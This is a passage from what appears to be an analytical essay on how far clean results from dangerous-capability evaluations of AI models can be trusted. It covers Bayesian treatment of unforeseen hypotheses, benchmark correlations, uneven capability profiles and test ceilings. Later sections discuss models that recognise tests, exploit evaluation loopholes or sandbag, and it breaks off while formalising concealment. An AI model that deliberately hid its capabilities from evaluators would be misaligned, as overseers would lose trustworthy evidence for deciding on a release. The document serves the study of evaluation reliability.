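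| Different from "no capability" in the test | The test can bear on it, but the decision doesn't depend on it | The test can bear on it, and the decision depends on it |

An ordinary dangerous capability belongs in the bottom-right cell, because a model that has it will probably show it in the test and could also help somebody cause harm. The bottom-left cell contains hypotheses such as memorisation. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will pass, but it would help an attacker with a new problem no more than a model that failed. The top-left cell contains hypotheses that make no practical difference, such as rival accounts of which part of the network produces the wrong answers.

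The problem cases are in the top-right cell, where a model has the capability but the test doesn't detect it. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a model that has learned from genomic data to spot threats that human experts miss. It might do no better than an incapable model on tests of known threats. A model that fails on purpose belongs in the same cell.

The rule that an alternative hypothesis matters only if it predicts something different is correct for predictions about deployment. A developer who would be right to release the model under either of two hypotheses doesn't need to find out which is true. The rule is false for predictions about test results, because a hypothesis can predict the same scores and, if true, could still make the release a disaster. People go wrong when they accept the rule because it is true of deployment, then dismiss a strange hypothesis because it would produce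 the same scores.

Dawid and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting a theory as an alternative only if it fits the existing data and makes distinguishable predictions about future experiments. For an evaluator, the existing data are the test results and the future experiment is the release, so their alternatives are the hypotheses in the top-right cell.

The rows differ by degree. A capability that a test detects only 10% of the time is almost in the top row, because a clean result is only weak evidence against it. A capability can also change rows when the test changes. GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflows was close to the top row while evaluators used the original scaffolding, and better scaffolding moved it to the bottom row. Evaluators can deliberately move a worrying hypothesis to the bottom row by designing a test that would give a different result if the hypothesis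 were true. They don't know what test to design for an unconceived alternative, so they can only ask how likely it is that one is true.

### Whether "something else" can have a probability

Bayes' rule requires the total probability of the evidence E. If H1 to Hn are the hypotheses on the list, this is

P(E) = P(E given H1) × P(H1) + … + P(E given Hn) × P(Hn) + P(E given C) × P(C)

C is the catch-all hypothesis that something not on the list is true. The formula requires its prior, P(C), and its likelihood, P(E given C), and it isn't obvious where either number could come from.

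Several statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962. In *The “catch-all” factor*, George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Probabilities must add up to one, so anyone who leaves some probability for hypotheses they haven't thought of doesn't know what the probabilities of the listed ones should add up to.

Leonard Savage answered that one can always complete a list of hypotheses with "something else". He thought its probability, though perhaps poorly defined, was usually very small. His example was a chemist who asks for the melting point of californium. The question leaves out the possibility that the element turns to vapour without melting, or that it behaves like glass. The chemist can still calculate how probable each melting point is, assuming there is one.

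Barnard objected that only a well-defined hypothesis gives a probability to the data, and he asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

Dennis Lindley called this a red herring. He said that a posterior probability is conditional on there being nothing new, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant hypothesis tomorrow, statisticians will include it. Another participant objected that the hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley replied that it was never zero, since he might have reserved a probability of ε for other hypotheses. Mathematicians usually write ε for something small, but Barnard pointed out that this ε could be anything up to 1, and said, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley did not care what its value was as long as it was not one.

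Lindley's answer is good enough for someone who only wants to compare the hypotheses on the list. If a clean result leaves odds of 40 to 1 that a model lacks a capability rather than having it in a form the evaluators considered, those odds hold whatever the size of ε. But a regulator deciding on a release has to compare the probability that the model is dangerous in any way with the probability that it is safe, and that depends on ε. Barnard made the same distinction when he said that likelihoods give the odds on one hypothesis over another, but not on that hypothesis "as against the rest of the universe".

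He also warned that people can't directly compare probabilities that depend on different lists of hypotheses. Two developers might each report a 2% chance of danger after clean tests, but if one considered three threats and the other thirty, the first has probably left out more.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon later raised the same difficulty about science in general. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes him as calling the likelihood of evidence given the catch-all hypothesis "utterly intractable". Salmon advised comparing the hypotheses one has, without trying to calculate a probability for the rest.

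Open-minded Bayesianism turns a similar idea into a formal method. Its supporters keep the catch-all on the list but give it either an indefinite probability or none. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, they take its probability from the catch-all and leave the ratios between the older hypotheses unchanged. The method is consistent, but its conclusions hold only on the assumption that the truth is already on the list. Jellema points out that a criminal court can't work with such a conclusion, because it has to decide whether the defendant is probably guilty, not just whether guilt is more probable than the other scenarios it has heard. The regulator can't work with one either, for the same reason.

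de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox Bayesian view, on which the catch-all has a probability like any other hypothesis. Critics say that nobody can judge the probability of a hypothesis whose content nobody knows. She replies that people can know useful things about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Imagine somebody with a wrapped book who has never heard of short stories and can think only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor poetry. Similarly, physicists who know how many past theories have collapsed can reasonably expect that an unformulated theory will replace their own.

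She adds that many hypotheses on the list are just as hard to judge. A person with no training in physics understands candidates such as supersymmetry and quantum gravity no better than "something else". Bayesians who refused to handle anything whose probability was hard to judge would have to abandon much of their subject.

Her reply seems right about the prior. It shows that people can have evidence about the catch-all's probability, though not that the evidence will give them a precise figure. It also shows that Savage's remark that the probability is usually very small lacked support from experience. The remark needs that support because it is a factual claim about how often lists turn out to be incomplete.

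Much of Salmon's difficulty about the likelihood disappears when the result is clean. The catch-all includes unforeseen capabilities that the test would reveal and others that it would miss. Those it would miss belong in the top-right cell of the table. By definition, a model with one of them would produce a clean result about as reliably as an incapable model would, so their likelihood is close to 1 even if nobody knows what they are. Choosing their prior is still difficult.

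### When a small prior is safe to ignore

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that leaving the catch-all hypothesis out of the calculation can lead to enormous errors, even if its prior is tiny.

In their example, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads to decide how to fill an urn with 10^15 balls. If it lands heads on the first toss, they follow theory A and label one ball Z and the rest A. If it first lands heads on the second toss, they follow theory B and label one ball Z and the rest B. This continues through the alphabet to theory Z, under which every ball is labeled Z. If 26 tosses produce no heads, they start again. Theory A has a prior of about 0.5, theory B about 0.25, and theory Z only about 1.5 in 100 million.

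Now suppose that a statistician leaves out theories X, Y and Z, which have a combined prior of about 1 in 10 million, and then draws a single ball. It is a Z. Every remaining theory gave that draw the same probability, 1 in 10^15, so the draw doesn't favour any of them, and the statistician's probability for theory A stays at 0.5. But under theory Z the draw was certain. With all the theories included,

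P(A given a Z ball) ≈ (0.5 × 10^−15) / (10^−15 + 1.5 × 10^−8) ≈ 3 × 10^−8

The correct probability of theory A is about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints 3 in 10 million, but its figures give the smaller number.) The statistician overestimates this probability by a factor of about 15 million by leaving out theories with a combined prior of 1 in 10 million.

Fitelson and Thomason also give an example about the shape of the Earth. Suppose we were 99.9999% sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere that rests on nothing, and gave a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners, a prior of 1 in 10 million. If every photograph from space then showed four corners, the probability of the sphere should fall to around 0.1%. Someone who had left out the tetrahedron as too silly would still put the sphere at about 99.999%.

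They conclude that one can ignore unknown theories only if it is certain that none of them makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable. Neither condition holds for the urn, because every theory in the calculation makes the Z ball almost impossible and one that was left out makes it certain.

A simple bound shows why the conditions work. Let r be the combined prior of the omitted hypotheses. Let K be the probability of the evidence according to the hypotheses that remain, which is the sum of each one's prior multiplied by its likelihood. Since no likelihood can exceed 1, leaving out the others inflates the probability of each remaining hypothesis by a factor of at most

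1 + r / K

In the urn example, r is tiny, but K is about 100 million times smaller. The bound also shows that the condition about known theories needs a qualification, because a known theory that makes the evidence probable will not help much if its own prior is as small as r.

The paper is about the history of science, not AI, but its mathematics also applies to evaluations. Suppose evaluators think it 80% likely that a model lacks a dangerous capability, in which case it is certain to produce a clean result. They divide the other 20% between a capability they have considered, which the test would detect 90% of the time, and an unforeseen one, which it can't detect. After a clean result, the probabilities are as follows.

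| Prior of the unforeseen danger | Unforeseen danger after a clean result | Considered capability after a clean result | Total danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 7.5% |

The hypothesis of no capability predicts the clean result so well that K is about 0.8, and the unforeseen danger becomes only about a fifth more probable. Whether an evaluator can leave this danger out therefore depends on the prior they gave it. At 0.1%, leaving it out barely changes the other figures, but at 5% it makes up most of the danger that remains, so the evaluator has to include it.

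Whether 0.12% is negligible also depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the highest tolerable probability of danger is about 0.1%, and the probability of the unforeseen danger exceeds that by itself. Fitelson and Thomason's conditions ensure that omitting a hypothesis won't distort the probabilities of the ones considered, but the omitted hypothesis may still describe a danger too probable to accept.

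An evaluation is more like the urn example when a clean result is odd in some way. Suppose a model answers 40 questions with four options each and gets every one wrong. Reported as "scored below the threshold", this result would look the same as incapability. But an incapable model that guessed would get about ten right, and would miss all 40 only about once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose also that nobody had considered that a fault in the grading software might mark every answer wrong, and that this hypothesis deserved a prior of only 0.1%. After this result, its probability is above 99%. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the model, and the probability that the model has the capability goes back to about 20%.

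Evaluators need detailed results to notice that none of their hypotheses fits. An evaluator who records only whether a model passed or failed would miss clues such as the sudden change in how ChatGPT agent answered SecureBio's questions.

### What past omissions can show

To judge how seriously to take unconceived alternatives, the philosopher Kyle Stanford looked at the history of science. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a reply to him, he studied episodes in which scientists became confident in a theory by eliminating its rivals, but later scientists preferred a theory that the earlier ones had never thought of. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have unconceived rivals that are at least as plausible, and that we should use the current theories to make predictions without believing they are true.

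The reply puts this in Bayesian terms. Let b be the prior of the best theory and c the prior of the catch-all. Evidence that eliminates every other listed theory but doesn't count against the catch-all can raise the probability of the best theory only to

b / (b + c)

If a theory nobody has thought of is at least as plausible as the best known theory, ruling out the other known theories can never raise the best one's probability above one half. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities one after another are also reasoning by elimination. Suppose they start with an 80% probability that the model is incapable and a 5% probability that it has a danger nobody foresaw. However many tests come back clean, the probability that it is incapable can't rise above about 94% (80/85), because the tests don't rule out the unforeseen danger.

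But the reply argues that Stanford's record shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that the present theories have any. The same distinction matters for AI. Evaluators have missed abilities in earlier models, which is a reason to think they would miss an unforeseen danger in the next one. To estimate the prior, they would also need to know how often models have such dangers, and most of the known cases don't help much with that. GPT-4's ability to play Minecraft, for example, was a surprise, but people had thought of testing it.

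A good record is also limited evidence. Suppose a developer can point to 20 earlier models, none of which turned out to have a dangerous ability that evaluators hadn't considered. Even if 14% of models had such an ability, a record this good would occur about 5% of the time. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer would need an equally clean record across about 3,000 models. Some of the 20 may also have undiscovered dangerous abilities, and newer models are more capable. The record alone therefore can't justify a prior as low as 0.1%.

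Feeling confident that one has thought of everything doesn't help much either, since the scientists Stanford describes felt that too. A logically complete list of hypotheses, such as "the model has the capability" and "the model lacks it", also doesn't help much, because "has it" covers every way of having the capability, and these ways predict different test results. The reply gives an example from astronomy. Either the Earth's rotation completely explains the sun's apparent motion or it doesn't, but "it doesn't" is too general to predict whether astronomers should see the stars shift position during the year.

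The reply argues that there is more hope in the long run, because a theory probably has few serious rivals if it survives generations of serious attempts to replace it, fits well with theories in other fields, and comes from a scientific community that funds unpopular ideas. Scientists alive today won't see this evidence. The reply tentatively argues that, in the meantime, people may rationally be more optimistic or more pessimistic about the catch-all, partly because requiring them to be agnostic might disrupt science.

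This permissive attitude suits research better than release decisions. A physicist who is too optimistic about a theory mostly risks wasted effort and may keep a useful line of work going, whereas an overly optimistic developer puts other people at risk. If any prior from 0.1% to 5% were permissible, the total danger in the earlier example could be anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and a developer could pick the prior that allowed the release. Asking developers to state the prior before they see the results would at least make that harder.

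Finding an unforeseen danger in one model should also change the prior for later models. Under open-minded Bayesianism, each new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, leaving less for hypotheses still unconsidered. As the reply notes, Stanford's reasoning may instead support a larger catch-all, since discovering one unconceived theory is some evidence that there are more. Evaluators who had set aside 5% for unforeseen dangers and then found one would be unwise to set aside less for the next model.

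### What a failed search can show

Evaluators can also search for alternatives. If a long and serious search finds none, that seems to be a reason to think few exist. Dawid and colleagues call this the No Alternatives Argument and prove it valid under fairly weak assumptions. They had in mind theories such as string theory, which physicists can't yet test by experiment.

The proof concerns a theory H, an unknown number of alternatives to it, and the difficulty of finding them. It assumes that:

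- The number of alternatives and the difficulty of finding them are independent.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes the search more likely to fail, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely to fail.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes H more likely to be adequate, which means consistent with all past and future observations.
- Once one knows how many alternatives there are, the failure of the search reveals nothing further about whether H is adequate.
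- For at least one pair of numbers that are both possible, the smaller number makes both the failure of the search and the adequacy of H more likely.

Given these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives always raises the probability that H is adequate. The failure makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, and H is more likely to be adequate when there are few. This holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain.

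The theorem doesn't determine how large the increase is. Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search also raises the probability that the problem is too hard for the people searching, possibly by more than it raises the probability of H.

Suppose evaluators have concluded that a model cannot cause a certain harm, and then look for further routes to it. They think it equally likely that there are none or several. Their conclusion has a 90% chance of being right if there are none and a 50% chance if there are several, or 70% overall. They also think such routes are equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If there are several, the search has a 10% chance of failing when they are easy to find and a 90% chance when they are hard.

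Suppose the search fails. The probability that the conclusion is right rises from 70% to 77%, and the probability that such routes are hard to find rises from 50% to 63%. After the same failed search, the conclusion would have been only 71% likely to be right if the evaluators had known from the start that the routes were hard to find, and 86% likely if they had known that the routes were easy to find.

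A search for threats therefore has a detection power, just as a test does. Evaluators could try to measure it by asking a new team to look for routes that other experts already know about and counting how many it finds. If the team missed most of them, its failure to find new routes would give little reassurance. Even if it found most of them, it might still miss unknown routes, because the known ones might be easier to think of.

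Dawid and colleagues also suggest, more informally, that the record of similar theories could supply the starting probabilities. If the theories in a research programme keep making correct predictions, they probably had few rivals. Stanford draws the opposite lesson from much the same kind of evidence, so we have to look at a field's own record to see which lesson applies to it. AI evaluation is too young for its record to show much.

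### When doubt is reasonable

Courts must deal with unconceived alternatives without waiting for such a record. A judge or jury usually compares a few stories about what happened, and the true one may be a story nobody in the courtroom has thought of. Jellema argues that guilt is not proven if there are good reasons to believe that the court has probably missed plausible stories in which the defendant is innocent. Without such reasons, the court may assume it has considered every plausible story. A bare possibility, such as Queen Elizabeth II being the murderer, does not create a reasonable doubt.

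Choosing the best explanation can still mean overlooking hypotheses nobody has considered. Jellema uses the example of a house with a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Something else happened" explains none of this, so even a ridiculous story about aliens would explain more. Anyone who always accepts the best available explanation will therefore never accept "something else", however probable it is. Evaluators could make the same mistake when a model fails a test. "The model lacks the capability" may be the best explanation anyone has proposed, even if an unforeseen capability is quite likely.

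Jellema doubts that anyone can say in advance how much an unconceived story would change the case, because that depends on its details. Whether such a story is likely to exist is an easier question, and four kinds of evidence bear on it. All of them have counterparts in safety evaluations:

- The quality of the investigation. A long search by open-minded people with enough resources is more likely to have found the alternatives. For a model, this would include outside experts and people who want to prove the developer wrong.
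- The quality of the existing stories. If they leave important facts unexplained, a better one probably exists. An evaluator should worry if a model fails easy tasks and passes harder ones for no apparent reason.
- The quality of the evidence. Good evidence suggests where to look for other stories, while a mass of poor evidence can hide them. Full records of how a model worked offer more clues than a table of scores.
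- The difficulty of the case. People are more likely to miss something in a complicated case than in a simple one. Threats that depend on new science are harder to survey than threats that have already occurred.

Careful work is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify the conclusion that no plausible alternative has been missed. Jellema imagines a lazy detective who arrives at a robbery to find the suspect already under citizen's arrest, a confession and clear camera footage. She hardly investigates, but she is right to think that she hasn't missed a plausible alternative. Another detective works hard and fairly on a murder with conflicting witnesses and misleading traces, and finds only one good suspect, but she still has reason to think that she has missed something. Evaluators of a pocket calculator are in the lazy detective's position. Evaluators of the most advanced models are closer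 to the hard-working detective's, and they would be mistaken to offer their diligence as proof that their list of threats is complete.

Jellema treats completeness as a condition that a court must be justified in accepting before it can convict. A developer can use the same evidence in a more graded way by working out how large the prior would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, with u as the prior of the unforeseen danger, the odds of danger after a clean result are

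(0.02 + 0.9 × u) / 0.8

If an unsafe release would be 20 times as bad as a delay, the developer should release the model only if these odds are no higher than 1 to 20, which means that u can be no more than about 2.2%. The developer only has to judge whether the investigation, the fit between the hypotheses and the results, the quality of the evidence and the difficulty of the problem justify a figure below 2.2%, not whether u is 0.3% or 0.4%. If an unsafe release would be 40 times as bad as a delay, the considered capability alone accounts for all the tolerable risk, and the developer needs a better test even before taking unforeseen dangers into account.

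## Whether results on tested capabilities carry over to untested ones

Evaluators can use a model's results on tested capabilities to estimate how likely it is to have an untested one. This helps if the capabilities draw on a shared general ability, because a model that is weak in one is then probably weak in the other. Evaluators can also look at earlier models. If each version has been only slightly better than the last, and the most recent one was harmless, the next is unlikely to be much more capable. Unlike a necessary-component argument, these inferences don't require an account of what the harm involves, but they do require evidence that the capabilities have been correlated in the past.

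Suppose that scores on a tested and an untested capability both follow a bell curve among comparable models. Let x be the model's tested score, in standard deviations above the average, and let ρ be the correlation between the two capabilities, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise in perfect step. Then, for the untested capability:

expected level = ρ × x

remaining standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²)

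Suppose also that 20% of such models have the untested capability at a dangerous level. The tested score changes that probability as follows.

| Correlation | Tested score one standard deviation below average | Average tested score | Tested score one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 17% | 35% |
| 0.73 | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| 0.88 | under 0.1% | 4% | 53% |

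If the capabilities are unrelated, the probability stays at 20% whatever the tested score. At a correlation of 0.5, a poor score is reassuring, but an average one barely changes the probability. The right-hand column is the most relevant to new flagship models, which tend to score above average on nearly everything. For them, a strong correlation is a reason to suspect a dangerous capability that nobody tested, so a developer who reports record scores in mathematics and coding can't cite the correlation as reassurance.

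### How closely scores move together

The two highest correlations in the table come from real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and reports a median correlation of 0.73. The median is only a little higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this agreement for its Capabilities Index, which sums up a model's ability in one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit

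score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Once the values are known, anyone can predict a model's score on a benchmark it never took. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, but theirs accounts for 71% of the variance in scores on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the curve fits the scores used to draw it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

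Other researchers have used factor analysis and related methods, which look for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component captured 79.4% of the variance across 96 model configurations scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half for the data behind the index. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance shared by 19 reasoning tasks. That 72% excludes variance specific to each task, so it overstates how well the factor would predict any one task.

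Zhu also ran a test closer to the evaluator's problem. Four of the twelve benchmarks simulate paid professional work or multi-step work with tools. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.88 in the table, but the typical error was still almost half a standard deviation. The other three of these benchmarks remained among the predictors each time, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test. It would also have been closer to the situation of evaluators who have tested nothing in a whole area.

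All these correlations are partly due to models improving over time. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will correlate with almost any other benchmark, because models that far apart rank in the same order on nearly everything. Evaluators usually want to know how a new model differs from its contemporaries, and benchmarks probably agree less when comparing those. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for model size. Shared variance (the square of the correlation) therefore fell from 41% to 23%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, the leading factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the data are also consistent with no fall.

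### Why scores might move together

A correlation among published benchmarks may not extend to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" describes two possible reasons for the correlation, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

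If the deep account is right, an untested capability such as designing pathogens will improve with general ability even if no developer trains for it, and evaluators can estimate it from other scores. If the contingent account is right, the correlation holds only among abilities that developers have chosen to improve. A dangerous skill outside that group could lag far behind for years, then jump when a developer starts training on something similar, such as drug design.

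Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent account. In its data, the largest component after the general one was high for models that did well on agentic tasks but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. This component was only borderline significant. The models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's investment in agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly noticed that several Claude models scored higher than the single number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

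A model's average score across general tests is a poor guide to any ability its developer has worked on especially hard, so evaluators should find out what the model was trained on before they infer anything from that score.

Evaluators can't measure how a capability nobody has thought of correlates with anything, so the best they can do is look at the range of correlations among known capabilities. Epoch AI found that its index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it is built from, but the lowest was 0.46. If a benchmark included in the index can correlate with it that weakly, evaluators have no good reason to assume a correlation of 0.90 for a capability that no benchmark measures.

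### Uneven profiles

Models with high average scores still fail at tasks that people find easy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these uneven capabilities "jagged" and reports that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

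*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the benchmark scores of 156 models. The researchers then gave ten recent models tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 on an easy version with images, and its score varied widely over three identical runs. Eleven human volunteers averaged 0.98 across all versions when they could also see a record of their past moves. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description, though the text contained no new information about the state of the search. An evaluator who had used only the images would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 was mediocre at keeping track of a search, because its difficulty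 was with the images.

The unevenness matters more because people have trouble predicting where a model will be weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Evaluators could likewise be wrong to treat two capabilities as close because they look alike to a human expert. Failure at a simple task also doesn't show that a model will fail at harder ones, since a model that miscounts the apples in a photograph may still find a flaw in a browser.

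Some abilities are discovered only because somebody uses a model in an unusual way. People who used the base version of GPT-4, before it was trained as a chat assistant, reported that it could sometimes tell who had written a passage. These reports are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how often it succeeded. But an evaluator wouldn't have guessed this ability from scores in mathematics or law. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists efficient methods for inferring rare or suppressed capabilities as an open research problem, which suggests that its contributors don't think general scores are enough.

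Results carry over even less well from one kind of behaviour to another. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), three benchmarks of how safely agents behave ranked the same 18 models differently, with a median correlation of only 0.22. These benchmarks measure propensity as well as skill, so the low correlation doesn't contradict the high correlations among capabilities. Among the study's first seven models, safety on one benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 with a score on another, which looked like a trade-off, but among all 18 the correlation was 0.02. An evaluator who estimates how two dangerous capabilities are related from the few models tested on both could easily be as wrong.

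### Trends from one model to the next

Developers often base their arguments on how a model compares with others in their own series, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5. This assumes that capabilities grow smoothly, and on average they do. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is close to the 0.56-unit difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

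Small differences in the trend can produce large differences in a forecast. Ho and colleagues used the trend to forecast the length of task, in human working time, that the best models could complete by October 2028. Their central estimate was 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A developer who planned safeguards around the middle of that range could have them ready far too late or years before they were needed.

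A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in particular skills. Kearns tested this by leaving out one of his 19 tasks at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the rest. He then fitted the relation between those abilities and the omitted task on the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the top 20%. On 13 of the 19 tasks, the predictions were more accurate than the fit to the lower scores. But a few misses were so large that the average squared error rose from 0.86 to 1.16. On a task called Web of Lies, which had seemed among the more predictable, the error rose from 0.48 to 4.84.

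This pattern creates a difficulty for safety. Extrapolation from weaker models usually worked, so a developer who relied on it would grow confident in its predictions. But that past success would do little to help the developer identify which capability was about to depart from the trend.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han point out that evaluators who base their forecasts on earlier underestimates will aim their next tests too low and underestimate again. They add that danger might follow an S-shaped curve as general ability grows, with a long flat stretch just before a steep rise. A developer on the flat stretch would see reassuring results from several models in a row.

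### When the tests stop too low

Both kinds of inference need accurate scores to start from, and scores become less informative near the top of a test. The curve behind Epoch's index shows by how much. Its steepness at a score s is

α × s × (1 − s)

The score rises with capability at a rate of 0.25α when the score is 50%, and 0.0475α when it is 95%. Because the rate at 95% is about a fifth of the rate at 50%, the same noise in the score makes the estimate of capability about five times as uncertain. A toy model in the post *a benchmark is a sensor* gives a similar result. One score produces an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75 on Epoch's index, while a score of 95% produces 176 ± 4. The post assumes the noise is constant, which it notes is inaccurate near the ends of the curve.

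The curve is just as flat at the bottom. A model that scores near zero on a very hard test could be far from the dangerous level or just short of the point where its score would start to climb. A near-zero score therefore gives little warning of how soon a later model might pass. Ho and colleagues say they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models have done well on them yet.

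In 2026, METR reached the limit of the time horizons it could measure reliably. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours" and could not responsibly be more exact, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or longer. If a model completed three of those five, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The result is a good lower bound, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could carry out a month-long intrusion.

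General capability scores could fill some of the gap. Ho and colleagues used their scores to predict METR's time horizons and accounted for 85% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, so in principle the scores could be used to estimate horizons that METR couldn't measure. But they checked the relation only on models within METR's range. Nobody knows whether it holds beyond 16 hours, and finding out would require building longer tasks, which is slow and expensive and is the work that estimating from general scores was meant to avoid.

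Bova and colleagues calculate what a low ceiling can do to a warning system. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the test suite a detection rate at each level. If a model has reached level y, and the threshold for concern is T, the probability that the tests fail to show it has crossed the threshold is

exp(−(sum of the detection rates from T to y))

They set the threshold at 5 and let the model climb to 10. In the weaker of their two suites, the detection rate is the same at every level, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 0.1. A rate of 0.5 per level reproduces this, since exp(−0.5 × 5) is 0.08. With the earlier example's sudden drop to 0.1 at level 6, the rates over those five levels add up to only 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to 0.4. The suite is as good as before at and just above the threshold. The increase comes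 entirely from higher levels, where the model is even more dangerous and evaluators are now less likely to notice the crossing.

If the threshold lies well above level 6, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%, and the quality of the easier tests makes no difference. These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they could not work out detection rates for real evaluations. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests well above it, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the exact values. A developer who waits until models saturate the old tests before commissioning harder ones will have the poorest detection when the models are changing most.

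### From the test to real use

Even when a test measures the right capability at the right level, its results may not match what the model does after release. Researchers call this difference the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues say reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

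Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do outside them. A model that finds a loophole scores higher than its ability deserves, and test tasks are often tidier than real ones. Strong benchmark results also don't guarantee that people will benefit from using a model. In the Hong trial, very few beginners completed the core laboratory tasks even with a model's help. When a test overstates ability, a finding of no dangerous capability is more convincing, since a model that fails on tidy problems will probably fail on messy ones too.

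A clean result is unreliable when the model performs better in use than in testing. This can happen if the model underperforms because it detects that it is being tested, or if users have more time, better tools or more background material than the evaluators had. The developer may also have changed the system since the evaluation. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that current disclosure practices don't reliably connect published evaluations to the systems people use. Rules that require developers to report a "material change" seldom specify how much a model's behaviour must change before it counts. A customer in October may therefore be using a system that differs from the one evaluators tested in July, and have no way to find out.

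Evaluators also usually test one agent at a time, while a developer or an attacker can run hundreds. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each. One agent with one attempt per step finishes the task about once in a thousand tries. If ten agents attempt each step and the group continues from the first success, at least one succeeds at a given step 99.9% of the time, and the group finishes the whole task 99% of the time. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's agents exchanged information and worked on the attack together.

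The calculation assumes that the agents can recognise a success and that their failures are independent. Copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, and a large group can waste effort or spread a mistake, so the real advantage could be much smaller. Testing a single agent can't show how much smaller, because it doesn't measure how well the agents share work or check one another.

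## What concealment by the model does to a clean result

If a model sandbags (fails a test on purpose), evaluators record the same clean result that an incapable model would produce. Better proxies and stronger elicitation may not help, because the model can deliberately fail the improved test too.

Let c be the probability that a model with the capability conceals it throughout testing, and let d be the test's detection power against a model that doesn't conceal. A capable model can then get a clean result either by concealing or by being honest and escaping detection:

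probability of a clean result from a capable model = c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)

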